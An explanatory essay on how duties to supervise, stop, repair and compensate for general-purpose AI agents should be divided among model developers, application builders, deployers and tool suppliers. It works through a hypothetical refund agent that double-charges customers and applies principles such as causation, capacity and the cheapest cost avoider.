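# Dividing supervisory and correction duties between developers and deployers of general-purpose AI agents

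## Who shapes an AI agent's conduct, and which duties stay with people?

A general-purpose AI agent is a software system that plans a task and carries it out by operating other programs, with limited human review of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, process orders and answer customers. Few agents are built and run by a single organisation. A model developer trains the underlying AI model, an application builder turns that model into a product, and a deployer, such as a bank or shop, uses the product under its own authority. Many agents also use software from a tool supplier, such as a payment company. Each organisation in this value chain controls some of what the agent does and knows some of what can go wrong, so the duties to supervise the agent, stop it when it errs and repair the damage could fall on any of them.

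### The parts of an agent

European Union law does not define the term "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the existing rules for both apply to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the term for systems that act independently in pursuit of complex goals, with people checking on them only occasionally. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots and classifiers because their models do not control the sequence of steps.

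Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Suppose an employee tells an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. The employee chose the goal but none of these steps. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the choice of goal "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, and the choice of steps "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. Because the agent has solution autonomy, its actions can surprise the user.

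Anthropic says an agent has four parts: the model, a "harness" around it, tools and an environment. When dividing duties, it also helps to consider permissions, data and people separately, because different organisations often control them.

The model supplies an agent's general ability. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that developers train such a model on a broad exercise, such as filling in missing words, rather than for a particular job. Other firms can then adapt the model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer need not know their purpose.

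The application builder creates most of the harness. Anthropic uses the term for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its place in a task and affects anything outside itself.

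A tool is a program that the model can call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that the model writes a message to the tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again with that response included. Some calls, such as those that send an email or delete a file, are hard or impossible to reverse. Permissions determine which calls go through. In Anthropic's own apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool by whether it can change records or only read them, whether its effects are reversible, what access it needs and how much money is at stake. It also advises them to have a person review large refunds and payments until they are confident in the agent.

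An agent's conduct also depends on the data it can reach and the people who use it. The same agent can reach different files on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too. Users set its goals and answer its questions, but Anthropic concedes that they sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task brings dozens of them.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount a trial that suggests an AI agent's surroundings affect its conduct. Anthropic had its model run a small vending business. In Anthropic's own offices, a second attempt with improved models and better oversight tools went much better than the first. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two offices are thin evidence, and chance may have played a part. Still, the model was the same in both places, so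 a developer who had tested it only in its own offices would have misjudged how it would perform elsewhere.

### The parties and their names

Writers on agents use a handful of words for the parties, and they use them for different ones.

| Name used here | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
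| Application builder | Provider of an AI system | Deployer | Developer | Operator |
| Deployer | Deployer | User | Developer or user | Operator or user |
| Person whom the agent's actions affect | Affected person | Recipient | User, if they talk to the agent | User, if they talk to the agent |

In a sentence such as "the deployer must monitor the agent", "deployer" therefore means the shop under the EU AI Act but the software firm in Reed and colleagues' usage. They find the Act's terms unhelpful and want a word for the firms, possibly several, in the middle of the chain. "Developer" is equally ambiguous, since OpenAI uses it to mean a customer who builds on its models.

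The two laboratories classify people by their role in the conversation with the model, so a shop that buys a finished agent has no fixed place in either scheme. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* calls everyone who submits inputs "users", including the businesses that its constitution calls "operators". These documents cover tool suppliers mainly in terms of their programs' output, which the model should by default treat as information rather than instructions.

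### Responsibility before and after the event

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, describes the company as "ultimately responsible for Claude". It also says that operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies "take on responsibility" for appropriate use on their platforms. Both statements can be true if there is more than one kind of responsibility.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four kinds of responsibility, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A party is causally responsible for an outcome if its contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. Several parties can meet this test for the same outcome, and meeting it does not imply blame. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Liability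 is exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay. Moral responsibility means that an outcome was a party's own doing and that the party has to answer for it, which requires that it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blaming the party also requires showing that it fell short of a duty.

Role-responsibility concerns what somebody must see to, whereas liability and blame concern what has already happened. Porter and colleagues treat a duty as necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability, because an AI system can do harm even when everyone around it did their job properly. They therefore criticise a UNESCO recommendation under which responsibility and liability should "always" follow from a party's role. A duty can also apply without a finding of fault. For example, a firm may have to switch off an agent whose error it did nothing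 to cause.

An AI agent can take over a task without taking over the duty behind it. If an agent issues a refund, for example, the debt to the customer still belongs to a person or an organisation. The law does not treat agents as persons, so an agent cannot owe anything or be liable. In ethics, Porter and colleagues follow the standard view that AI systems are not moral agents. Philosophers have variously argued that these systems lack sentience, understanding, or the capacity to act on motives of their own. Some philosophers disagree and hold that machines can be responsible in a weaker sense, with control and retraining as the sanction, but someone would still have to do the retraining.

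The nearest person need not carry every duty. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair role-responsibility should be clearly defined, suit its context, be feasible in practice and not clash with the holder's other duties. Expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds fails the feasibility test. A person who is given such a duty anyway may become a "liability sink", the one person who bears the legal burden for failures that began elsewhere.

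Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried liability, because Uber settled with the family out of court and prosecutors found that the company was not criminally liable. The opposite danger is the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible.

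### The duties that remain

Reed and colleagues examined regulation of online platforms, data protection, UK financial services and AI, and found the same four stages of governance in each: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what failed. They list five duties that Article 26 of the EU AI Act places on an organisation using a high-risk system. It must follow the instructions, maintain competent human oversight, see to the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge.

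Both lists are fuller on the running of a system than on its victims, who need to hear of a fault and to recover what it cost them. With those needs added, eight residual duties (duties that stay with people after an agent has taken over the task) are left to divide:

- Assess before use. Find out how the agent handles the cases it will meet, and look again when any of its parts changes.
- Set limits on the tools, data and sums of money it can touch, and fix the points at which a person must approve.
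- Watch what it does, closely enough to notice a fault.
- Stop the agent, or the function that is failing.
- Repair: remove the cause and undo the effects where possible.
- Inform customers, the other firms in the chain and any authority with a right to know.
- Compensate people for losses that a repair cannot undo.
- Learn from the fault, and change the tests, limits or design so that it does not recur.

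Supervisory duties include setting limits, monitoring the agent and keeping the means to intervene. Corrective duties include stopping the agent, repairing the damage and telling people what happened. Compensation depends more than the other duties on establishing who was at fault, but a customer who has paid twice is owed a refund of the second payment regardless of fault.

Reed and colleagues doubt that organisations can keep supervising in their usual way. They argue that oversight is meaningful only when the overseer has visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act, and that an agent cannot reliably explain its own decisions. If they are right, a duty to monitor fails the test of feasibility whenever it falls on a firm that cannot see what the agent is doing.

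### An invented case: the refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shoe retailer runs a customer-service agent that a software firm built on a developer's model. The agent moves money through a payment tool from a fourth company. It approves refunds and arranges exchanges, and when the new pair costs more, it charges the customer's card for the difference. One night the developer updates the model. By the next afternoon, the agent has refused refunds to customers who were clearly within the returns policy and charged others twice for one exchange.

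The update is a likely cause, since the new model may be worse at this job. Under the policy, customers can return "unworn" shoes. The old model took the customer's word, but the new one treats a remark about trying the shoes on indoors as an admission of wear. The new model also repeats its request when the payment tool is slow to respond, whereas the old one waited.

The fault may equally have been in the application for months. The software firm had found the old model too lenient, so it added an instruction to be very strict about returns, which the new model follows literally. The firm's code also sends payment requests without a reference number, so the payment tool cannot recognise a repeat. The old model seldom repeated a request, so nobody noticed.

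The agent's permissions could also explain the trouble. In the same week, the retailer cut off the agent's access to orders more than two weeks old, so it can no longer find some valid purchases. This could explain the refusals without the update playing any part. The retailer had also long let the agent charge cards without anyone's approval, so a stray second request went through.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Under the causal test in Porter and colleagues, the repeated request, the missing reference number and the open permission could each be a necessary part of what produced a double charge. The developer, the software firm and the retailer would then all be causes of it, but that would not settle which of them, if any, had neglected a duty.

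On the first day, each company has different evidence. The retailer has the complaints, the policy and the sales records, so it can tell a valid refund from an invalid one, but it may not know that the model has changed. The software firm has its instructions and a log of tool calls, so it can see when the refusals began, but it may not see every input the model received or how the model reasoned. OpenAI, for instance, may insert system messages without its customers' knowledge, and it hides the model's reasoning from them, though it sometimes provides a summary. The firm also may not have been watching, since Anthropic observes that operators often do not follow conversations in real time.

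The model developer knows what it changed and may be hearing of similar problems from other customers, but it has had no reason to study a shoe shop's returns policy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of design, tools and surroundings. The payment company sees pairs of identical, properly authorised charges a few seconds apart, and cannot rule out that some customers meant to buy two pairs of shoes.

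Pooling these records would help, but commercial confidentiality often keeps knowledge of risks inside one firm, as Reed and colleagues point out. The software firm could also run the refused cases through the old model, changing nothing else. If the old model approves them, the update played a part, but someone would still have to judge whether the new model or the old instruction was defective. The test takes time, and it works only if the developer still offers the old model and the retailer can mark which refunds were valid. Until the test is finished, customers will keep paying twice unless one of the four companies switches off the agent, or at least its ability to charge cards.

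## Why can no one seem responsible when many parties contribute?

Each of the four companies behind the refund agent could truthfully point to something another had done. Political theorists had already found the same difficulty in government, and Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any one of them.

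Thompson thought that the two usual ways of assigning blame among many contributors both distorted the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical approach blames whoever is at the top. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, later observed that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much for it, and that doing so often ends the search for anyone else responsible. The collective approach blames the whole organisation, which leaves every member equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's actions or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

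These questions identify more people than one might expect if the investigator describes the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people may have skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. An executive need not have foreseen that a particular team would neglect a particular procedure, but any competent official should expect some faults because they are so common in organisations. Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage from a large failure can exceed what the individuals involved can fairly be blamed for.

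### From government offices to software

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum took up the problem for computing in a 1996 essay. She returned to it as one of the authors of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In her account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for a harm for which they are to blame, and they are to blame if they caused it by doing something faulty. She feared that computers would produce more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward, and described four barriers:

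- Many hands work on a system, which obscures who caused the harm.
- Developers treat "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming, so an error does not look like anybody's fault.
- People blame the computer, which cannot answer for anything, and stop looking for the humans behind it.
- Software companies keep ownership of their products while denying liability for them in their terms of service.

Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at several levels. Within a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a program. Separate teams write separate parts and use other parts from outside the company. The finished program then depends on other programs and on hardware, which can itself fail.

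Machine learning strengthens the excuse about bugs, as Cooper and colleagues explain with a hypothetical system that detects skin cancer. If the developer promised 94% accuracy, it can describe any missed cancer as an expected error. A software firm could say the same of a wrongly refused refund. The excuse is fair for an occasional error within the promised rate, but much weaker when errors jump overnight, because the promised rate no longer describes the system.

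### Is responsibility missing or only hard to find?

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the "problem of many hands" in a 2015 book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They say the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. This excludes cases where an individual is responsible but investigators lack the evidence to identify them. The definition is about individuals, but it also applies to a value chain if each company counts as one member.

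Whether anyone counts as responsible depends partly on the test for individual responsibility. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and a release by either one breaks a limit. The test is whether a factory could have prevented the breach whatever the other did. Neither could, because the other was always free to release its pollutant. Neither is therefore responsible, even if only one of them pollutes, which is a good reason to think the test is too lenient.

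The refund agent's double charges are the reverse of this case. If the repeated request, the missing reference number and the open permission were all necessary, then the developer, the software firm or the retailer could have prevented the charges alone. They did not know about one another's choices, which made responsibility hard to find, but by Thompson's standard that ignorance does not excuse the software firm. Programs commonly repeat a request when a reply is slow, so a competent builder of a payment system would plan for repeats whichever model it used.

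The wrongful refusals come closer to meeting the definition. Suppose the refusals had nothing to do with the agent's access to old orders. A model that reads a returns policy closely is not obviously defective, and the software firm had good reason to ask for strictness because the old model had been too lenient. "Unworn" is an ordinary word for a shop to use. The agent turned honest customers away only because the model's close reading, the firm's instruction and the shop's wording were combined. If each company acted reasonably on what it could know, none of them is to blame.

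The companies may have been responsible together, although they share contracts but hardly a common aim. Van de Poel and co-authors allow for this, because they include groups that have no common aim but that one can reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid harm. The developer, the software firm and the retailer could have arranged to test each new model on the shop's own returns before it went live. If it was reasonable to expect that of them, they fit the definition, because they failed together at something that none could have done alone. This would be an ordinary failure by one company if arranging the test had been the software firm's job, but nobody had given it that job.

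Writers on AI disagree about whether this problem can be solved. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions, including gaps between organisations, under which accountability for AI is impossible according to its framework. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful and regard tracing a harm back through reused models as a solvable technical challenge. They are probably right about the double charges, since a good log of requests would show where each repeat began. But the log would not settle who should have tested the new model against the shop's policy.

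### Ignorance, powerlessness and unassigned duties

There are different reasons why no one may seem responsible. Thompson noticed that the people in an organisation who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. A party may also know enough and be able to act, but never have been assigned the task. Giving people more information may not help if they lack the power to act, and neither more information nor more power will help if everyone thinks the duty belongs to someone else.

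Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest. Assessing risk properly requires knowing how the developer built the model and how its customers will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both. Reed and colleagues add that a firm may be unable to warn others of a risk because it does not know it has created one.

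Companies can remedy this ignorance by sharing information with each other. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data flows along the chain and adopting banks' "know your customer" checks, so that a provider learns what its customers intend. They admit that such checks, and monitoring for misuse, reveal only a step or two of the chain. In the refund agent's case, it would have helped a good deal if each company had told the next about the update. If the developer had announced it and the software firm had passed the notice on, the retailer could have watched the next morning's refunds more closely.

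A notice is of little use, however, to a company that can neither postpone the update nor stop the agent. According to Cobbe and colleagues, typically no one has overall control of an AI supply chain, and what control exists is uneven. A large provider depends only slightly on each customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for a critical part of its business. The provider can therefore set the terms and change or withdraw the service when it likes. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in the United States, software providers have shifted risk management onto their users, and warn that this undermines safety when users lack practical control. The retailer therefore needs the power to act, such as a switch to stop the agent or a right to keep the old model until it has tested the new one.

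Cobbe and colleagues analyze how AI services work but don't measure how often ignorance or powerlessness leads to harm. They also wrote before agents were in wide use, and mainly about pre-built models that customers reach over the internet. But the refund agent depends on such a service, so their points about visibility and power apply to it directly.

### "It was not my role"

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies ranging from small startups to multinationals. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they saw dealing with it as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

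One interviewee had no time in his week for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. An engineer who built demos of machine translation did not consider it his job to address bias in the output. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed "the final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies was relieved to have program managers between him and the users, and thought he should not be in customer conversations at all. A user-experience researcher said that filling in the ethics assessment "was not my role", although he was the one who talked to customers. Another interviewee felt like a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose buyer had used it to make gun barrels.

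The translation engineer seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating plain facts about how his work was organised, and they did not take the other remarks for excuses either. They trace the attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each programmer can ignore the insides of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages programmers to treat the people affected by their work as one more part they can ignore. Participants thought that control over harm grew as a product came closer to its final use, yet even those closest to the users passed responsibility on.

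Some interviewees did act beyond their own part. One team removed features from its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Others could still build a recognition system by training their own models, but the team had made misuse harder. Similarly, a company that cannot guarantee an AI agent's good behaviour may still be able to make a particular fault less likely.

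The sample cannot show how common these attitudes are, because Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals. The interviews also dealt mostly with foreseeing harm during development. A programmer who thinks little about distant users might still respond at once to a report that customers were paying twice, though the report would have to reach someone who considered it their responsibility.

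Widder and Nafus describe three ways forward, which differ in how much of the modular culture they give up. The first and least disruptive keeps that culture and has a manager spell out who does what, with documentation that accompanies the model and is extended at each hand-off. This deals most directly with unassigned duties, but it gives no say to people outside the chain, such as the shoe retailer's customers. The second is for companies to strengthen the links between them by writing obligations into contracts and asking their suppliers harder questions. The third and most radical is to build software with the people who will use it. A team in North Carolina met with community health workers weekly for 19 months, and fortnightly for six more, to produce a patient intake form. A model developer with millions of customers could not do this for each of them, but a software firm might do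 it with one retailer.

### What agents make worse

All of this applies to ordinary AI services, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the companies in a chain. They criticise the EU AI Act's assumption that companies further down the chain can manage risks by relying on assurances from those above. To oversee an agent, the companies further down would need timely, detailed information and the technical means to monitor or override its actions.

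An agent may also change which companies are in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a chain can differ each time it runs. A system that spots a face in a video, for example, may send the picture to another company's recognition service, and nobody can be certain which companies took part until the result is in. The chain can vary even more when an agent chooses its own tools. It might settle one complaint with a single call to the payment tool, then consult a courier's database and a translation service before settling the next. A list of responsible companies drawn up when the retailer bought the agent could be wrong within days.

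Gardhouse and colleagues call the position of tool suppliers the "thorniest." Tools give an agent much of its power, but their makers are neither providers of general-purpose models nor providers of AI systems under the Act, so their responsibilities are left largely to contracts. The payment company in the refund case could see the paired charges, but it has no duty under the Act's main roles to look for them. Other laws can apply to such firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. A phone company is only a rough parallel to a payment tool, but the fine shows that a regulator can hold a supplier responsible without first determining what everyone else in the chain did wrong.

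Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents deal with other companies' agents. Suppose a customer's shopping agent asks the refund agent for an exchange, and the refund agent asks a courier's agent to collect the old shoes. Each agent may have its own model developer, application builder and tool supplier, so about a dozen parties could be involved in one exchange. The shopping agent repeats its request if it gets no reply within a minute, but the refund agent treats every message as a new request. When a reply is late, the courier is booked twice, collects one pair and charges for a second visit. Each agent has followed its instructions, and no company's records, read alone, contain an obvious error.

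Gardhouse and colleagues say that in such settings somebody needs information about the whole system of interacting agents, which no single participant can gather. They propose that the European Commission's AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report under the Act. Over some months, a central body could notice that certain kinds of agents work badly together. It could hardly stop the courier's second visit, because one of the companies would need to be watching and able to intervene. Gardhouse and colleagues give the subject only a paragraph, and they argue their case without counting actual failures.

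### If everyone is to blame

The whole problem may come from mistakenly assuming that each party's responsibility shrinks as more parties contribute. If two lifeguards ignore a drowning swimmer whom either could easily have rescued, each is fully to blame for the death, even though the other was also there. By the same reasoning, a developer, a software firm and a retailer could each be fully responsible for a double charge, and a fourth company at fault would not reduce the responsibility of the other three. The law recognises something similar in joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties.

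Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, raise a related objection to Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose "problem of no hands" is much like the situation that van de Poel and co-authors define. Braham and van Hees call it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act jointly, and think this conclusion comes mainly from a flaw in method. Thompson, who always wanted to judge individuals one by one, would agree with part of this. The objection succeeds wherever each party did something faulty, as the lifeguards did. It has less force in the case of the wrongful refusals if every company there behaved reasonably.

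Even when it is clear who is to blame for a failure, someone still has to decide who will supervise the agent from then on. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* treats finding the point of failure and finding the party with the power to remedy it as separate tasks, both difficult when records are poor. If an agent is charging customers twice, the urgent task is to find a company that can stop the charges, and that company may have done nothing wrong.

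Giving everyone the duty to act does not solve this. Each company may wait for another to go first, and Thompson thinks inaction is likely whether responsibility belongs to everybody or to nobody. Two companies may also act without telling each other, so that the retailer and the payment company both refund the same payment.

Thompson proposes investigating past failures mainly to assign duties for the future. The inquiry must still establish who did what. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and wrote in its report that "information was not shared". A reformer could not tell from that sentence whose job to redesign. After the inquiry, Thompson would appoint named overseers to monitor the organisation and correct its structure. If they neglected this duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many people had again contributed to the next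 failure.

Thompson admits it is ironic that appointing overseers to solve the problem of many hands adds more hands. This solution also requires someone with the authority to appoint them. A government can appoint an overseer for its own agencies, but none of the refund agent's four companies has authority over the other three. The companies would have to agree on who must act, or a law would have to decide.

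## On what principle should a duty go to one party rather than another?

Whoever assigns a duty to a company, by agreement or by law, needs a reason for choosing that company. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political philosopher David Miller (2008) considered how to divide duties over greenhouse gases among countries. He noticed that countries tend to pick whichever principle of fairness suits them. Arguing from principle still does some good, because no country can propose that it do nothing while all the others act and call that fair.

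The refund agent's four companies would probably behave much like the countries. A model developer would prefer to assign duties according to who knows the shop, while a retailer would prefer to assign them according to who controls the model. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed at least six principles that could determine which company should take on a duty, and these principles do not all favour the same company.

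### Cause and benefit

The most familiar principle is that whoever caused a problem should put it right. Miller discusses its environmental form, "polluter pays", under which a firm that pours chemicals into a river must clean it or compensate the victims. The principle discourages pollution, but Miller thinks it also reflects the more basic idea that people affect their surroundings and should answer for those effects, good or bad.

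Causation is a clear basis for assigning a duty when one party has made an identifiable change. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that if a business strips the safety guardrails from a model, the developer's liability should shrink and that of the deployer or user should grow. The paper also describes a harder case, in which a health chatbot answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. Both the model's tendency to make things up and the decision to use it in a risky context contributed, but no particular setting or line of configuration explains the error. The double charges are closer to the chatbot case, since the developer, the software firm and the retailer may all have contributed. Applying the principle also requires an investigation, which takes time, and it cannot determine who should watch an agent that has not yet gone wrong.

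Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the investigation by looking at who accepted what. His "Downstream Principle" comes from Promise Theory, a formal account of how independent parties cooperate. Nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, and the receiver of an output is free to refuse it. Whoever accepts an output and acts on it is therefore responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. This would put most of the burden on the retailer or the software firm. But the argument depends on the receiver being able to refuse, and a retailer that did not know the model had changed had no reason to consider refusing. Burgess expects that complicated cases will more often end in a compromise among several parties than in finding a single culprit.

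Another principle assigns burdens to those who benefit. Miller reasons that a team member who deserves a share of the good the team produces can also properly be made to pay for the harm. The retailer saves on wages, the software firm collects a subscription and the developer charges for use of the model. If the payment company takes a fee on every charge, it earns two fees when a customer pays twice. It is reasonable to share the cost of putting things right according to benefit, but benefit is a poor guide to who should do the work, because a party such as the courier who delivers the exchanged shoes also profits from the agent and can do nothing about its errors.

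### Capacity, knowledge and dependence

Under the capacity principle, the duty goes to whoever is best able to carry it out. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the usual example of a child drowning near a crowded beach, where the best swimmer seems to have the greatest duty to help. Miller objected that "capacity" mixes how effective a person would be with how great a burden they would bear, because the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. The post responds that only ability and opportunity count, so someone whose work clothes would be ruined by the sea is as able and as obliged to save the child as someone in a swimsuit.

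The disagreement matters for the wrongful refusals. Suppose the developer could end them by restoring the old model, but only for all its customers at once. It is able to do this, but a hospital or a bank may depend on the improvements it would withdraw. Miller's version suits companies better here, because much of the burden would fall on other people rather than on the developer. The blog post allows that burdens may matter apart from reducing capacity, so both approaches could lead to the same verdict.

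Experts on AI tend to place responsibility with the developer. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of risk. For nearly all of them, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible. One expert's reason was that these developers decide the model's design and default settings. The experts rated governance bodies similarly high. But the survey was about broad risks, many of which a developer can reduce for everyone at the source, and not about details specific to one deployer, such as what a shoe shop means by "unworn".

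According to Reed and colleagues, Fraser and Suzor (2025) argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. Read strictly, this could excuse both the retailer, which knows that the refusals are wrong but cannot change the model, and the developer, which can change the model but has not heard about the refusals.

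Fraser and Suzor avoid this result by asking what a party needs to know. They treat a hazard as a set of conditions, made up of what the system allows, where people use it and how the organisations around it work, rather than as a particular wrong output. Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* gives the example of "companion" chatbots. Nobody controls what such a chatbot writes the way a carmaker controls an airbag, but companies marketed some of these products to people in poor mental health, made them available to children and let users choose cruel or possessive characters. Seeing the danger in those decisions required no special knowledge of the model.

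The same reasoning applies to the double charges. An agent is dangerous with any model if it can charge cards without approval, sends requests without a reference number and runs on a model that another company may replace overnight. The retailer controlled the permission and the software firm controlled the reference number, so each knew about and controlled part of the hazard. Knowledge must include whatever a company could have found out with reasonable effort, because otherwise a company could shed its duties by not looking.

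In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that one party has a special responsibility for another to the extent that its actions and choices can affect the other's interests. He thought this explained duties to children, clients and friends better than promises did. He also argued that when someone depends on several parties together, those parties must organise a scheme to protect that person.

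The shoe shop's customers depend most on the retailer, which has their money and decides whether to refund it. It is also probably the only one of the four companies they knowingly dealt with. They depend on the software firm and the developer too. On Goodin's view, these three and the payment company should have arranged in advance to catch faults that none of them could catch alone. A rich competitor has no special duty to the customers, even if it could refund them all, because their interests do not depend on its choices.

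### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should, as far as justice allows, reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the least expense.

Suppose that double charges would cost $30,000 a year in refunds, complaints and staff time, and that any one of three precautions would prevent them all. The software firm could add reference numbers for $1,000. The retailer could pay a clerk $25,000 to approve each charge. The developer could inspect the payment code of every application built on its model, for $2 million. The software firm is the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody else acted, the retailer's precaution would still be worth taking because it costs less than the harm, but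 the developer's would not be because it costs more.

In practice, nobody may know these figures. Calabresi suggested that when it is unclear who could avoid a loss most cheaply, the loss should go to the party that can most cheaply bargain with the others to prevent it. That might again be the software firm, which deals with both the developer and the retailer. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) uses a similar idea as one factor among several. It recommends considering the stage of an AI system's life at which safety measures would be most efficient, along with each party's expertise, the setting, what a component supplier should foresee and how much each party contributed to the harm.

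One problem with Calabresi's cost calculation is that, on its own, it could leave customers with the loss. The cheapest precaution might be for them to check their own bank statements, which takes each of them a minute. Goodin's principle would not leave them with the loss, because they depend on the companies' care.

### Where the principles agree and part

The table shows how the six principles apply to both faults, on the assumption that the model's close reading, the firm's strict instruction and the shop's wording together caused the refusals.

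| Principle | Who should deal with the double charges? | Who should deal with the wrongful refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Developer, software firm and retailer | Developer, software firm and retailer |
| Benefit | All four, with no clear order | Mainly the retailer, which keeps money it owes |
| Capacity | Software firm, which can correct its code | Developer, which can change the model for every shop |
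| Knowledge joined with control | Software firm and retailer | No company alone |
| Dependence of those at risk | Retailer first, then the others | Retailer first, then the others |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Software firm | Probably the software firm, testing on the retailer's past returns |

For the double charges, three of the six principles support giving the software firm the duty to correct the payment code, and none rules it out. A law or contract that did so would be easy to defend on almost any theory. The principles of benefit and dependence also support giving the retailer a duty, but mainly to ensure that the customers are repaid.

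The principles diverge much more sharply over the refusals. If we set aside the software firm and assume that only the new model and the shop's wording matter, the developer has the greatest capacity, since one correction could help every shop with a similar policy. But the retailer has the best knowledge, since only it can say with authority which shoes it meant to take back.

If the developer held the whole duty, it would have to judge returns policies it has never read. It might make the model more lenient, which could cause trouble for an insurer that needs its policies applied strictly. A retailer with the whole duty would have to correct a model whose internals it cannot access. It could rewrite "unworn" as "not worn outdoors", but only after discovering that the wording was the problem, and the next retailer would have to discover this again.

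Correcting the refusals takes both knowledge and capacity, so neither company should be excused because the other has more of one. A sensible division would have the retailer check its refunds and report wrong ones with examples, while the developer announces changes and investigates the reports. If they disagree about whether a refusal was wrong, the retailer should decide, because the policy is its own. The developer should decide whether a change to the model is safe for other customers. Reed and colleagues favour a similar division, in which responsibility is allocated by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but the regulated business that uses the AI remains primarily responsible.

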